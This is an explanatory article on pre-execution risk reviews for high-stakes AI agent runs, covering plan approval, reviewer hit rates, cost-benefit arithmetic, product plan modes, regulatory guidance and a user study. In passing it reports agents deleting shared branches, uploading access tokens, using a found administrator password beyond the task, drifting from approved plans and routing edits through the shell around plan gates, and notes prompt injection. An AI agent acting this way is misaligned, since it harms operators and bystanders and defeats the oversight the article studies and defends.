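# Risk review before high-stakes AI agent runs

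## What a risk review before an agent run consists of

A pre-execution risk review examines what an AI agent plans to do and what could go wrong, and ends with a decision on whether the agent may start. Surgical teams, construction crews and software departments have long used similar checks. For AI agents, the practice developed mostly in programming tools, and by 2026 several large makers of coding agents offered a mode in which the agent writes a plan and waits for someone to accept it.

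### Agents, runs and stakes

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built on a large language model, that plans and takes actions over several steps to reach a user's goal. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, notes that there is no agreed definition and describes agents as having some degree of independent planning, decision-making and action. Agents act through tools, which are programs that let the model edit a file, run a command, change a database or make a payment.

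An agent run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the instruction to the last action. OpenAI's *Codex Manual*, written for its coding agent, describes a run as a loop in which the software calls the model, performs any actions the output indicates, and repeats until the task is complete or the user cancels. The operator is the person or organisation that starts the run and is responsible for it.

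Most runs can do little damage. A run is high-stakes if it could cause serious loss that is hard to undo, or harm people outside the task. The clearest sign is that the agent could do something irreversible, such as making a payment or publishing a password. Working on a shared system also raises the stakes, because the agent can break things for people who don't know about the task. So does access to credentials or money, because a password the agent happens to find may unlock far more than the task needs. IMDA ties risk to what actions an agent can take, how reversible they are, and how autonomous the agent is. The wording of a request is a poor guide to its risk, because a request like "Tidy this up" is harmless on a test copy but high-stakes on the live system.

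Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's internal log. Agents deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and tried to restructure a production database. Anthropic names four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager and go further than the user would approve in order to finish the job. It may make an honest mistake about what an action will touch. Someone may have planted hostile instructions in a file or web page the agent reads, an attack known as prompt injection. Or the model may pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic did not see in practice when it wrote the piece.

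### The five steps

A full review consists of a written plan, a risk assessment, a reading by a reviewer, a decision, and a link between what the reviewer approved and what the agent then does. Many organisations have only some of these parts.

The agent normally writes the plan, although the operator can write or edit it. OpenAI's glossary defines a plan as the proposed or tracked steps for completing a task. Microsoft's *What is GitHub Copilot plan mode* describes a typical plan as having a summary, ordered steps, and checks that would show whether each step worked. Before writing the plan, the agent reads the relevant files and asks about anything ambiguous, such as which server the operator means. Microsoft advises extra suspicion when an agent asks nothing about a complex, underspecified request, because the agent has then guessed the missing details.

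The risk assessment describes what the plan could damage and how to recover from that damage. The agent, the operator, an independent specialist or a second model can draft it. It is the easiest step for a product to omit. Microsoft's planning agent considers which steps are reversible, yet none of the three standard sections in its plans covers risk. An operator who wants a list of risks generally has to ask for one.

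A reviewer then reads the plan or proposed action. The reviewer may be the operator, an independent person such as a database administrator, or an automated reviewer, which is a model separate from the acting agent that can allow or block the plan or action. Sources disagree on how much the reviewer should see. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends showing human reviewers the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences, and warns that review becomes a formality if they see only the proposed action. Anthropic instead hid the agent's own explanations from its automated reviewer so that the agent could not talk it into a bad decision. When Anthropic put the explanations and the tool results back, the reviewer did worse on a test set of overeager actions. Each approach may be right for its own kind of reviewer,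 although a fluent plan can persuade a human reviewer in the same way.

Two numbers describe how well a reviewer performs. The hit rate is the share of harmful plans or actions it stops, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless ones it stops. Anthropic's automated reviewer had a hit rate of 83% on 52 real overeager actions and a false alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary ones. Fifty-two is a small sample, and these were single actions, not plans. Both rates matter because a reviewer who approves everything raises no false alarms but stops no harm. The goal is calibrated trust, which means trusting a plan or result when it is right and distrusting it when it is wrong.

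The reviewer can approve the run, approve it with conditions, ask for changes, or refuse it. Usually the operator decides, but an organisation can require a second person or let an automated reviewer settle the easy cases. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes such a policy for single actions. The automated reviewer may approve low- and medium-risk requests, must refuse critical ones, and needs sufficient authorization from the user to approve high-risk ones. The agent should not approve its own plan. Plannotator, a tool for reviewing agents' plans, lets the agent criticise its plan but leaves the decision to a person. AWS adds that the system should normally block the operation if nobody answers in time, and that it should record who decided, on what, and when.

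The last step is to secure plan adherence, which is how closely the run follows the approved plan. Otherwise, the earlier steps have no practical effect. The weakest way to do this is to give the agent the plan as an instruction. A stronger way is to restrict what the agent can technically do, for example with a database account that has limited permissions or a sandbox, which is an enforced boundary around the files and networks a program can reach. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that if a user says "don't push" in conversation, the automated reviewer in Claude Code treats that as a reason to block. But the reviewer re-reads the conversation at each check, so the limit can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation to save space. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic tells users to write a deny rule. If the plan changes during the run, Plannotator advises treating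 it as a new proposal that needs a new decision.

### A worked example: old customer records

Suppose an online shop keeps 412,000 customer records in a live database, and a manager asks an agent to "clean up old customer records". The manager hasn't said which records count as old or what to do with them. Anthropic reports a similar case in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent issued a delete command for every shared branch that matched a pattern, but the user may have meant only the local copies.

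With read-only access to the database, the agent writes this plan:

1. Treat a customer as old if the orders table holds no order from that customer since 1 December 2023. A count finds 61,300.
2. Copy those records to a backup file.
3. Delete them from the customers table in batches of 5,000. A rule in the database deletes each customer's orders and invoices at the same time.
4. Count the remaining records and report the total.

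The risk assessment is short.

| Question | Answer |
| :--- | :--- |
| What could be lost? | Contact details for 61,300 people, with their orders and invoices. The accounts department needs the invoices for tax. Some customers may hold unspent gift cards. |
| How would anyone notice? | A wrong total shows at once. A wrongly deleted customer shows only when that person logs in or asks for a refund, perhaps months later. |
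| How would someone undo it? | Last night's backup restores the whole database in about three hours but wipes out every order placed since. The file from step 2 could restore single records, though nobody has tested it. |
| When should the run stop? | When a batch touches more records than planned, when the database returns an error, or when a record carries an unspent balance. |

The shop's database administrator reads both documents and knows something that the database does not contain. In 2025 the shop bought a smaller competitor, and 8,900 of the 61,300 customers came from there. Their orders sit in another system, so they look inactive. The administrator also sees no reason to delete anything today, and approves the run on these conditions:

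- Mark the records as archived and delete nothing. Clearing the mark undoes the run.
- Leave out the 8,900 imported customers and anyone with an unspent balance. That leaves at most 52,400 records.
- Use a database account that can read the tables and change the archive column, with no right to delete or to change anything else.
- Archive 500 records first, then wait until the administrator has checked them.
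- The approval lapses at 18:00. A different cut-off date needs a new approval, and so does any later deletion.

These conditions differ in strength. The database enforces the restricted account, and would reject a delete command even if the agent had lost track of its instructions. The limit of 52,400 is only a written instruction, so an agent that misread it could archive too many customers, and someone would have to notice. Because the first condition has made the run reversible, that mistake would now take an afternoon to fix.

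### What the review is not

In per-action approval, the agent asks for permission during a run before taking a single action, such as running a command. The reviewer sees the exact command that will run, whereas a plan only predicts what the agent will do. But the request may leave out important context. At step 3 of the original plan, it would have shown the administrator a well-formed delete command and nothing about invoices or the purchased competitor. Long runs also cause approval fatigue, where the reviewer pays less attention as requests accumulate.

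Once the run starts, a person or a program monitors the agent's actions and their results and can interrupt the run. Monitoring can catch problems that people could not foresee when planning the run, such as hostile text in a web page. Anthropic runs a probe that scans what the agent reads for such text. A monitor helps against an irreversible action only if it intervenes before the action completes.

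A pre-execution review examines one run as a whole, after the decision to deploy a model or an agent and before any approval checkpoints within the run. The deployment decision comes much earlier and covers a whole class of runs. IMDA describes a "green light" for deployment, with testing beforehand and a gradual roll-out and monitoring afterwards. The people who give it cannot know what a manager will ask the agent to do months later. IMDA also wants human approval at checkpoints within the work, for instance before high-stakes or irreversible actions, as one of its measures against automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too readily. Joint guidance from national cybersecurity agencies also keeps human approval for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*.

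### Plan approval in current coding agents

In a plan-then-approve workflow, the agent writes a plan and may act only after someone approves it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a plan mode of this type, in which it reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan while the software blocks edits to the source code. The user can open the plan in a text editor and change it. Anthropic lists three options once the plan is finished: approve it and continue in auto mode, approve it but confirm each edit by hand, or keep planning.

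The first answer accepts the plan and hands later permission decisions to an automated reviewer. That reviewer works from a general list of dangerous actions, including production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage and irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. Because the list does not come from the plan, an action could depart from the plan and still pass if it looked safe on general grounds. If the user started the session with the option to bypass permissions, the software no longer stops the agent from editing before the plan is approved, although the agent still has instructions not to.

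GitHub Copilot, in Microsoft's code editor VS Code, more clearly separates approving a plan from approving the agent's tool actions. After the agent has researched the project and asked its questions, the editor shows a card with the plan. Microsoft's *Plan work with agents in VS Code* tells the user to check that the plan stays within the request, fits the project, states its assumptions and includes tests that would prove the change works. The user can send comments back to the agent, and can't approve the plan while any comment is unsent. Depending on the session, the user can then approve and start, approve without starting, let the agent continue autonomously, or reject. Microsoft calls the two approvals "separate decisions" and asks users to look at the session's permissions before implementation begins.

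Grok Build, from xAI, has only a partial gate. According to xAI's *Plan Mode*, the plan review appears even when the user has switched on automatic approval for everything else, and the agent may edit only the plan file until the user approves the plan. But the block applies only to editing tools, so the agent can still write to disk through the command line, and the helper agents it starts are exempt. This gap matters for the customer database because an agent usually reaches a database through a command or a connector, not a file editor. Claude Code has a milder version of the same problem. Its plan gate covers edits, but commands during planning go to the automated reviewer or a permission prompt. According to Replit's *Plan Mode*, planning changes neither code nor data, and clicking "Start building" both approves the plan and switches the agent into its building mode.

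Agent makers mostly recommend planning for hard tasks rather than dangerous ones. OpenAI's *Best practices* suggests it when a task is complex, ambiguous or hard to describe. Cursor's *Plan Mode* recommends it for work that touches many files or has unclear requirements, and says it can be skipped for quick changes and familiar jobs. Microsoft is the exception, and lists irreversible steps, such as changes to a database's structure or to firewall rules, as a reason to plan first. A team that followed the usual advice might well not review a job like deleting old customer records, because it is quick and familiar.

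### How a review could reduce harm

There are four ways in which a review might prevent damage, and they do not stand or fall together.

Writing the review may be enough to reveal a risk, even if no reviewer reads it. To fill in "what could be lost", for example, the agent or operator has to check what depends on a customer record, and so finds the invoices linked to it. This works only if the writer looks things up instead of just producing plausible sentences, and it does little to catch a mistake in the plan that the writer also makes.

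The reviewer may see what the writer missed, as the administrator did with the 8,900 imported customers. The reviewer needs knowledge or a point of view that the writer lacks to do this, and enough time and attention to use it. An operator who knows no more about the database than the agent adds little here.

A third way a review can prevent harm is by limiting the agent to an approved scope. The restricted account would have prevented a mass deletion even if nobody had spotted a flaw in the plan. Of the four ways, only this one could also work against prompt injection, which happens after approval, or against a model that wrote a harmless plan but intended to do something else. It is also the only one an organisation could have without a review, by giving every agent narrow permissions from the start, but a review can fit the limits to the particular task.

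Finally, the review makes a named person accountable for approving the run. That person may read the request more carefully before signing, and after an accident people can check the record to see who knew what. But the review could also make the operator less careful because the administrator has signed, and the administrator less careful because the operator wrote the request.

A count of accidents alone cannot show whether the writing, the reading or the restricted account in a risk review prevents harm. A before-and-after study, which has no randomised control group, might find that an organisation lost less data once it introduced reviews, but the organisation may also have tightened its permissions or switched to a better model that month. Even a randomised trial of the whole package would not show which of the three parts was responsible for any improvement, and an organisation needs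 to know this if it wants to keep only the useful part.

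## When a review is worth its cost

A review costs something on every run but prevents harm on only a few. To decide whether it pays, an organisation can estimate the expected net benefit of one review, which is the average gain over letting the same run start unreviewed:

p·L·v·s·a − c − (1 − p)·f·k

The values in this table are invented, to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
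| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| p | Chance that the run as proposed does serious harm | 0.01 |
| L | Loss if it does | $200,000 |
| v | Chance that the cause of the harm shows in the plan | 0.5 |
| s | Hit rate on causes that show | 0.4 |
| a | Chance that an objection prevents the harm | 0.9 |
| c | Cost of reviewing | $50 |
| f | False alarm rate | 0.05 |
| k | Cost of a needless stop | $200 |

The expected harm from an unreviewed run is p times L, or $2,000. The cause of the harm is visible in half of the harmful plans, the reviewer spots 40% of the visible causes, and 90% of the reviewer's objections prevent the harm. Review therefore removes 18% of the expected harm, or $360 per run. Reviewing costs $50 and needless stops cost about $10 per run, so the net gain is about $300. If the other figures stay the same, the review breaks even when L is about $33,000.

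Over 10,000 such runs, 100 would do serious harm, and the plan would reveal the cause in 50 of them. The reviewer would object to 20 of those 50 plans and prevent 18 of the harms, but would also stop 495 harmless runs, about 25 for every useful objection. The reviews would save $3.6 million and cost about $600,000, although 82 harms would still happen.

The result is much more sensitive to some figures than to others:

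| Change to one figure | Net benefit per review |
| :--- | :--- |
| No change | +$300 |
| The false alarm rate is 30% | +$251 |
| The cause shows in only one harmful plan in ten | +$12 |
| Fatigue cuts the hit rate to 5% | −$15 |
| The chance of harm is 1 in 1,000 | −$24 |
| The loss is $10,000 | −$42 |
| A specialist's review costs $500 | −$150 |

The $15 loss under approval fatigue assumes that the tired reviewer still spends $50 worth of time. A reviewer who clicks "approve" after ten seconds costs almost nothing, so the review could even produce a small net gain, but it would prevent only about two of the 100 harms.

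Research on when to send an AI system's answers to a person often uses a simpler rule. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses a model that goes back to work by Murphy in 1977. In that model, a review is worthwhile when the chance of a fault exceeds the cost of the review divided by the loss it prevents. With the invented figures, that threshold is 1 in 4,000. But the rule assumes that a review always removes the fault. Accounting for hidden causes, missed causes, failed objections and needless stops raises the threshold to about a 1 in 600 chance of harm.

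Review can be pointless at any level of risk if the reviewer is poor enough. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves this for software that reads financial documents. If a large enough share of errors remains after review, accepting an entry costs less than checking it, however doubtful the entry is.

An organisation that sets a reliability target has to send more cases to a weaker reviewer, whereas the net-benefit formula would send fewer. In *READY or Not* (2026), a study of how reliably companies can deploy agents, lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 0.90 to 0.80 raised the average share of cases sent to people by 23 percentage points, to about 76%. If the heavier load also makes the reviewer less attentive, pursuing the target could make matters worse.

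### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats p as fixed, but writing a plan may lower it. If checking the facts for the plan cut the chance of harm from 1% to 0.8%, that would save $400 per run before anyone read the plan, more than the reviewer saves in the example.

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence for this effect. It analysed 21,120 runs in which coding agents tried to fix software bugs. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and test the patch. Agents fixed more bugs with this plan than without one, and still more when the software repeated the plan every five steps, but a poor plan was worse than none. However, Liu and colleagues supplied the plans instead of having the agents write them, and the study counted bugs fixed, not damage avoided. Some sensible-looking extra steps also made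 the agents less successful, so a compulsory risk assessment might do the same.

A sense of safety could instead raise p. An operator who knows that an administrator will check the plan may write a vaguer request or give the agent wider permissions. Because the review in the example lets through 82% of the expected harm, a rise in p from 1% to about 1.2% would cancel the gain.

The cost of a review, c, also includes more than the reviewer's hourly pay. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a worker who checks AI drafts while other tasks wait, and counts the delay to those tasks as part of the cost of checking. On that view, a plan worth reviewing when nothing else is waiting may not be worth reviewing when ten urgent jobs are.

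A company that would go bankrupt after losing $20 million should pay more than the expected loss to avoid it. Even an approved run may not be worth starting, because the formula compares a reviewed run only with an unreviewed one. In the example, $1,640 of expected harm remains after the review. If the run is worth less than that to the operator, it is better to cancel it or remove the dangerous permission first.

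### Why the plan may not show the danger

An agent writes its plan before it has seen most of what it will encounter. Suppose it plans to install an update and run the tests. The tests fail, and the agent finds an administrator's password in a settings file and uses it to change another system. Even a careful reviewer could have found nothing to object to in the plan. The plan also wouldn't show a prompt injection that occurs during the run.

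This is why v has an upper limit, however hard the reviewer tries. The limit is fairly high for a task like the customer database, where the agent can count the records and inspect the deletion rules before it changes anything. It is much lower for repairing an unfamiliar server, where most of the work is finding out what is wrong.

User complaints give a rough idea of where agents go wrong. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) identified 6,623 failures in Reddit posts about AI agents. Only 1.8% concerned an unexpected or needlessly complicated plan, while 11.5% concerned an agent that departed from the expected course, such as an agreed plan, and 7.5% concerned work outside the task. These percentages can't be used to set v. Mittal and colleagues warn that Reddit posts don't show how common each failure is. Also, a user who spots a bad plan can correct it before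 it causes a problem worth posting about. The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users, who rated the more severe failures as harder to notice.

Even when the plan is sound, the agent may not follow it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had agents write plans, then gave them those plans as instructions without enforcing them. The tasks included web browsing, bug fixing and simulated household chores. Agents carried out all the checkable steps in order in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the task. They followed long plans least often. On one set of web tasks, Qwen3.6 followed 62% of plans with fewer than four steps but only 4% of those with more than ten.

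Oota and colleagues did not test the strongest models of 2026, and skipping a step is often harmless. But their test allowed any number of extra actions between the planned steps. That is too lenient for a risk review, because an agent can complete every approved step and still do damage with one it added.

An operator can raise v by letting the agent investigate with read-only access before it writes the plan, or by rehearsing the run on a copy of the system. Splitting the run into stages also helps, because the agent can plan each stage using what it learned in the previous one.

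### Renewed approval after a change of plan

An approval covers only what the reviewer knew at the time, so it gives little assurance about a plan the agent writes later. But making the agent keep to the old plan can also be dangerous. Mittal and colleagues list following an outdated plan as a separate failure.

A second review can pay for itself. In the invented example, half of the original 1% chance of harm comes from causes that the plan does not show. Suppose half of those causes become visible at a checkpoint before any damage occurs. A second review at that point by an equally good reviewer would prevent another $180 of expected harm and cost about $60. The checkpoint has to come before the agent sends the payment, because that step is irreversible and a later review would prevent nothing.

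It is hard to decide which changes need a new approval. In most of the settings that Oota and colleagues tested, more than half of the runs broke the planned order or missed a step. A rule that stopped the agent at every departure from the plan would interrupt most runs in those settings and bring back the frequent requests that plan approval was meant to replace. Anthropic says it introduced plan mode partly because users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts.

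It makes more sense to ask for another review when a change to the plan could affect the risk. For example, the agent might want to access a new system, delete something it had planned only to archive, exceed the approved number of records, or use an account with more permissions. Reordering two read-only searches doesn't need another review.

Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, built its payroll agent this way, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues an authorisation that specifies which employee records the agent may use, the rules for expense claims and the maximum bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks any action outside those limits. The agent can change its steps without asking again, but it can't raise the maximum transfer, and the next month's payroll needs a new authorisation.

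In Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, the software can prompt the user again. AWS recommends limiting any standing approval to a specific command, form of input or resource. For higher-risk operations, it recommends either excluding them from standing approvals or requiring someone to reconfirm the approval regularly. It advises against approving all future operations of a given type, because that removes human oversight of them.

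### Reviewing every run or only some

The best reason to review every run is that it may not be clear which runs are risky until someone reviews them. "Clean up old customer records" sounded routine until the database administrator noticed the imported customers. An operator in a hurry also has a reason to call a run routine. If everyone must submit a plan, the reviewer sees dangerous runs even when the request sounds harmless or the operator is too optimistic.

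The sorting can rely on permissions instead of descriptions. AWS recommends that fixed rules make the final classification, because hostile text that fools the agent could also fool a language model that sorts its requests. A simple program can check whether the agent's account can delete records or send money. It will make some mistakes, but reviewing everything is an expensive way to correct them. If an ordinary run could lose only $1,000 and the other invented figures stayed the same, reviewing it would cost about $58 more than it saved. Reviewing all the runs marked as ordinary would pay for itself only if about one in six was really high-stakes.

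The case for selective review is that reviewers have limited time and attention. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that when people can review only a fixed number of cases, costs are lowest if they review those with the largest expected savings and skip any where review would cost more than it saves. Reviewing every run might also lead people to catch fewer problems in the few runs that matter, although experiments are needed to show how quickly their attention declines. IMDA calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale.

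*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models whether to review each action, assuming that errors spread through unreviewed actions. When the expected harm from an unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of actions. When expected harm reaches 80% of the review cost, the cheapest policy is to review almost all actions, and above 100% it is to review all of them. These shares come from chosen parameters, not data. The solution also has no term for harm that a reviewer misses, so with a poor reviewer, the case for reviewing everything would be weaker than the model implies.

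A sceptic can object to selective review on the grounds that nobody knows p and L well enough to rank runs, and that the ranking will fail on the unfamiliar run that does the most damage. Ranking by danger alone can also direct the reviewer to runs where review does little good. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should also depend on whether intervention can help and the resources it requires. An agent that will read hundreds of unknown web pages may be dangerous, but its plan gives the reviewer little to assess, and narrower permissions would probably do more good.

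Selective review has the better case overall, provided someone checks that runs are sorted correctly. An organisation can check by reviewing a random sample of the runs marked as ordinary. If many turn out to be high-stakes, the sorting rules let too many high-stakes runs skip review. If almost none do, the organisation has some evidence that it is skipping the right runs.

### Risk tiers in current guidance

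Guidance for agents generally sorts work into risk tiers and requires approval only in the upper ones. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* uses three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead, medium-risk actions go ahead while the operator is kept informed, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. An automated filter rejects clear policy violations before a person sees them. The approval request should include the agent's reasoning, the likely impact, and a history of the run so far.

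AWS's security guidance on critical decisions is stricter. Only read-only operations can proceed without review. A low-risk write needs one reviewer, and deletion, payments and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. The two pages differ on low-risk, reversible changes, such as marking a customer record as archived. AWS lets each organisation decide how many people must approve a higher-risk operation.

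Both pages classify individual actions rather than whole runs, so neither requires anyone to approve a full plan. A run could make 50,000 changes that each look minor. The security guidance partly addresses this by recommending that the rules also depend on how often the agent makes a request.

IMDA's framework starts with the agent's intended use. Its factors for the severity of harm, which correspond roughly to L, include reversibility and access to sensitive data. Its factors for likelihood, which correspond to p, include autonomy, task complexity and exposure to outside systems. IMDA gives no score or dollar amount at which approval becomes necessary.

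IMDA wants human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and for unusual behaviour such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work. Users may add their own limits, for example on purchases above a certain amount. IMDA suggests that the reviewer edit a complex plan before approving it. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require a written justification for the reviewer's decision. The framework does not specify when approving a plan can replace approving the actions within it.

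One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company filled in the missing thresholds. Dayos, which automates business software, scored each type of internal IT request by severity, reversibility and whether human review was realistic. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer's approval, and a reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. Dayos chose to keep the agent out of the riskiest 10%, which include security changes and updates to live systems, instead of adding a more demanding review.

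IMDA also recommends tracking how often people reject or change what an agent proposes, because a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. But in the invented example, an attentive reviewer objects to about 5% of runs, and nearly all of those runs are harmless. The rate would therefore mostly reflect false alarms and be of almost no use for estimating how many dangerous plans get through.

The EU AI Act is binding law, unlike the AWS and IMDA guidance, but its human oversight rule covers only high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely.

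Article 14 of the AI Act contains no general duty to approve a plan or an action before execution. The closest requirement covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. For other high-risk systems, the article doesn't specify when a person must step in or how good that person must be at finding errors. It requires providers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias.

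Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed its start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will come under the rule only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

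The Act's categories also differ from the risk tiers operators would use for individual runs. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents are not a separate category and that the high-risk rules apply only to agents that qualify as high-risk systems. Classification under Annex III depends on the intended purpose, so an agent that ranks job applicants would probably qualify, while one that deletes a shop's customer records probably would not, even if the deletion were irreversible. A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk label by adding a human reviewer. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a duty that follows from the classification, not a factor in deciding it.

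It is also unclear when an agent has changed enough to need a new legal assessment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the boundary between changes in behaviour that a provider expected during use and a "substantial modification" of the system as unsettled. The Commission describes its thinking on regulating agents as preliminary.

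## Experiments with people reviewing agents' plans

The cost example assumes that the reviewer notices 40% of the dangers visible in a plan, a figure chosen only for illustration. Since 2025, researchers have run several experiments in which people edit an agent's plan, check its actions or look for mistakes in its finished work. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) was the largest, with 248 participants, and none of the later experiments had more than 48.

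### The design of the largest experiment

Gaole He and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in online studies. Each participant used an AI assistant for six everyday tasks. The assistant wrote a numbered plan and then carried it out in a simulation, so no real money moved.

Each of the four groups had 60 to 64 people. In one, the assistant planned and acted alone. In another, people could edit the plan before the assistant started, by rewording, adding, deleting or splitting steps. A third group couldn't edit the plan but checked each action as the assistant proposed it, and could accept, comment on or replace it. The fourth group could edit the plan and also checked each action.

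In a pilot study, nine people rated how risky it felt to leave various tasks to the assistant. He et al. then chose three tasks from the riskier half (a pair of currency exchanges, a credit card payment and a TV repair booking) and three from the safer half (an alarm, a return flight and a week in Japan). All the riskier tasks came with flawed plans and all the safer ones with correct plans, so the design can't separate the effect of a bad plan from that of a risky task.

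The researchers scored every plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant it met all the requirements and gave every necessary detail. They counted a run as accurate if it reached the right result, even if the assistant took harmless extra steps. To measure calibrated trust, they asked participants whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome. Trust counted as calibrated if a participant trusted a plan that scored 5 or distrusted one that scored lower.

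### How editing changed the plans and the results

Editing made the plans slightly worse on average. Plans that nobody could edit averaged 3.8, while those in the two editing groups averaged 3.6 and 3.7. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, and they deleted steps about twice as often as they added them. Part of the decline arose because three of the six plans already had the top score, so edits could only maintain or lower it. Editing would also have little room to improve plans in an organisation whose agents mostly write good ones.

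This table gives the share of runs that ended in the correct result.

| Task | Plan supplied | No involvement | Checked actions only | Edited plan only | Did both |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 1. Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| 2. Credit card payment | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| 3. TV repair booking | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| 4. Weekday alarm | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
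| 5. Return flight | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| 6. Week in Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The differences between the averages could be due to chance. Editing the plan had a statistically significant effect on only two tasks, and the effects went in opposite directions.

On task 1, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both exchanges into one step, but the software turned each main step into a single action, so one exchange never happened. Every run with the original plan failed. Splitting the step would have fixed the problem, and the tutorial had explained the rule. But even when people could edit the plan, only about one run in eight succeeded.

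On task 4, the assistant had a correct plan for setting an alarm. It succeeded in 95% of runs with no human involvement, and in 75% when people could edit the plan but not check the actions. Reviewers in a real organisation could also make correct plans worse if they feel they ought to change something.

### Trust in flawed plans

Calibrated trust in the plans averaged 0.50 or 0.51 in every group. Someone who trusted all six original plans without reading them would have scored 0.50, because half were correct. On the flawed plans, the group scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.27.

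For people who couldn't edit, the score on a flawed plan is the share who distrusted it, which averaged about 13% over the three flawed plans. About 13% also distrusted the correct plans. Nobody had the option of stopping a run, so distrust isn't the same as an objection. If it were, the hit rate would have equalled the false alarm rate, and an objection would have carried no information about whether the plan was bad. Using 13% for both rates in the cost example cuts the net benefit of a review from about $300 to about $41.

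The measure underrates participants' judgement in one case. The plan for the credit card payment scored only 3, but the assistant still reached the right result in 78% of runs without help, so people who trusted it to work were usually right. The currency exchange is a clearer failure of judgement. That plan never worked, but of the people who had to accept it unchanged, 80% in one group and 89% in the other trusted it.

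He and colleagues think the plans misled people because they were plausible. Each had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the user had asked for, so a quick comparison with the request revealed few problems. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." The plan for task 1 even mentioned both exchanges. Readers had to work out how the software would convert the steps into actions to see the fault. He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action beside each step while the user edits the plan.

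A database administrator reading a deletion plan knows far more than the participants did about what the commands will do, and might judge the plan much better. But general familiarity with AI doesn't seem to be enough. Participants who reported more experience with automatic assistants were no better at judging plans, and slightly worse at judging whether the finished result was right.

### What checking the actions added

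A plan review can't catch a bad choice that the assistant hasn't made yet. In the trip to Japan, the plan was correct and included a step to select an itinerary, but when the assistant reached that step, it often picked one that didn't match the request. People who checked the actions saw the chosen itinerary and could compare it with what the user wanted.

People who checked had a success rate of 22% or 23%, compared with 3% or 6% for those who didn't. That is a large improvement, but more than three-quarters of their runs still failed, even though a person approved every action.

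Execution errors were common throughout the experiment. Of 717 runs in which the plan had the top score, 235 ended in the wrong result, usually because the assistant entered a wrong detail or failed to produce a usable action. But only 1.8% of runs with a plan scoring 1 or 2 succeeded, so fixing a very bad plan was worthwhile if a participant could recognise one.

He and colleagues conclude that involving people in execution brings more consistent benefits than involving them in planning, but the evidence for this is thin. Checking actions significantly improved results only on the trip task, and people who checked actions without editing plans did no better on average than those who did neither. The software also limited how much checking could help, because people who noticed a missing step during execution couldn't add it to the plan.

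### Workload and confidence

Participants filled in the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. Editing plans affected how mentally demanding, rushed and frustrating they found the work. Checking actions affected their ratings of effort and of their own performance. People who did both reported the heaviest workload. He et al. had planned for a 30-minute session and paid that group for ten more minutes.

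Participation also made people less confident. Those who edited plans were less sure of the plans, and those who checked actions were less sure of the execution. Their trust was no better calibrated, however, as they did not become more doubtful about the flawed plans in particular.

### How far the results carry over

The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is much weaker than the models behind the agents of 2026. A current agent would probably make fewer of the execution errors that participants caught on the Japan task. But the polish of the plans was part of the problem, and a current agent would write more polished ones.

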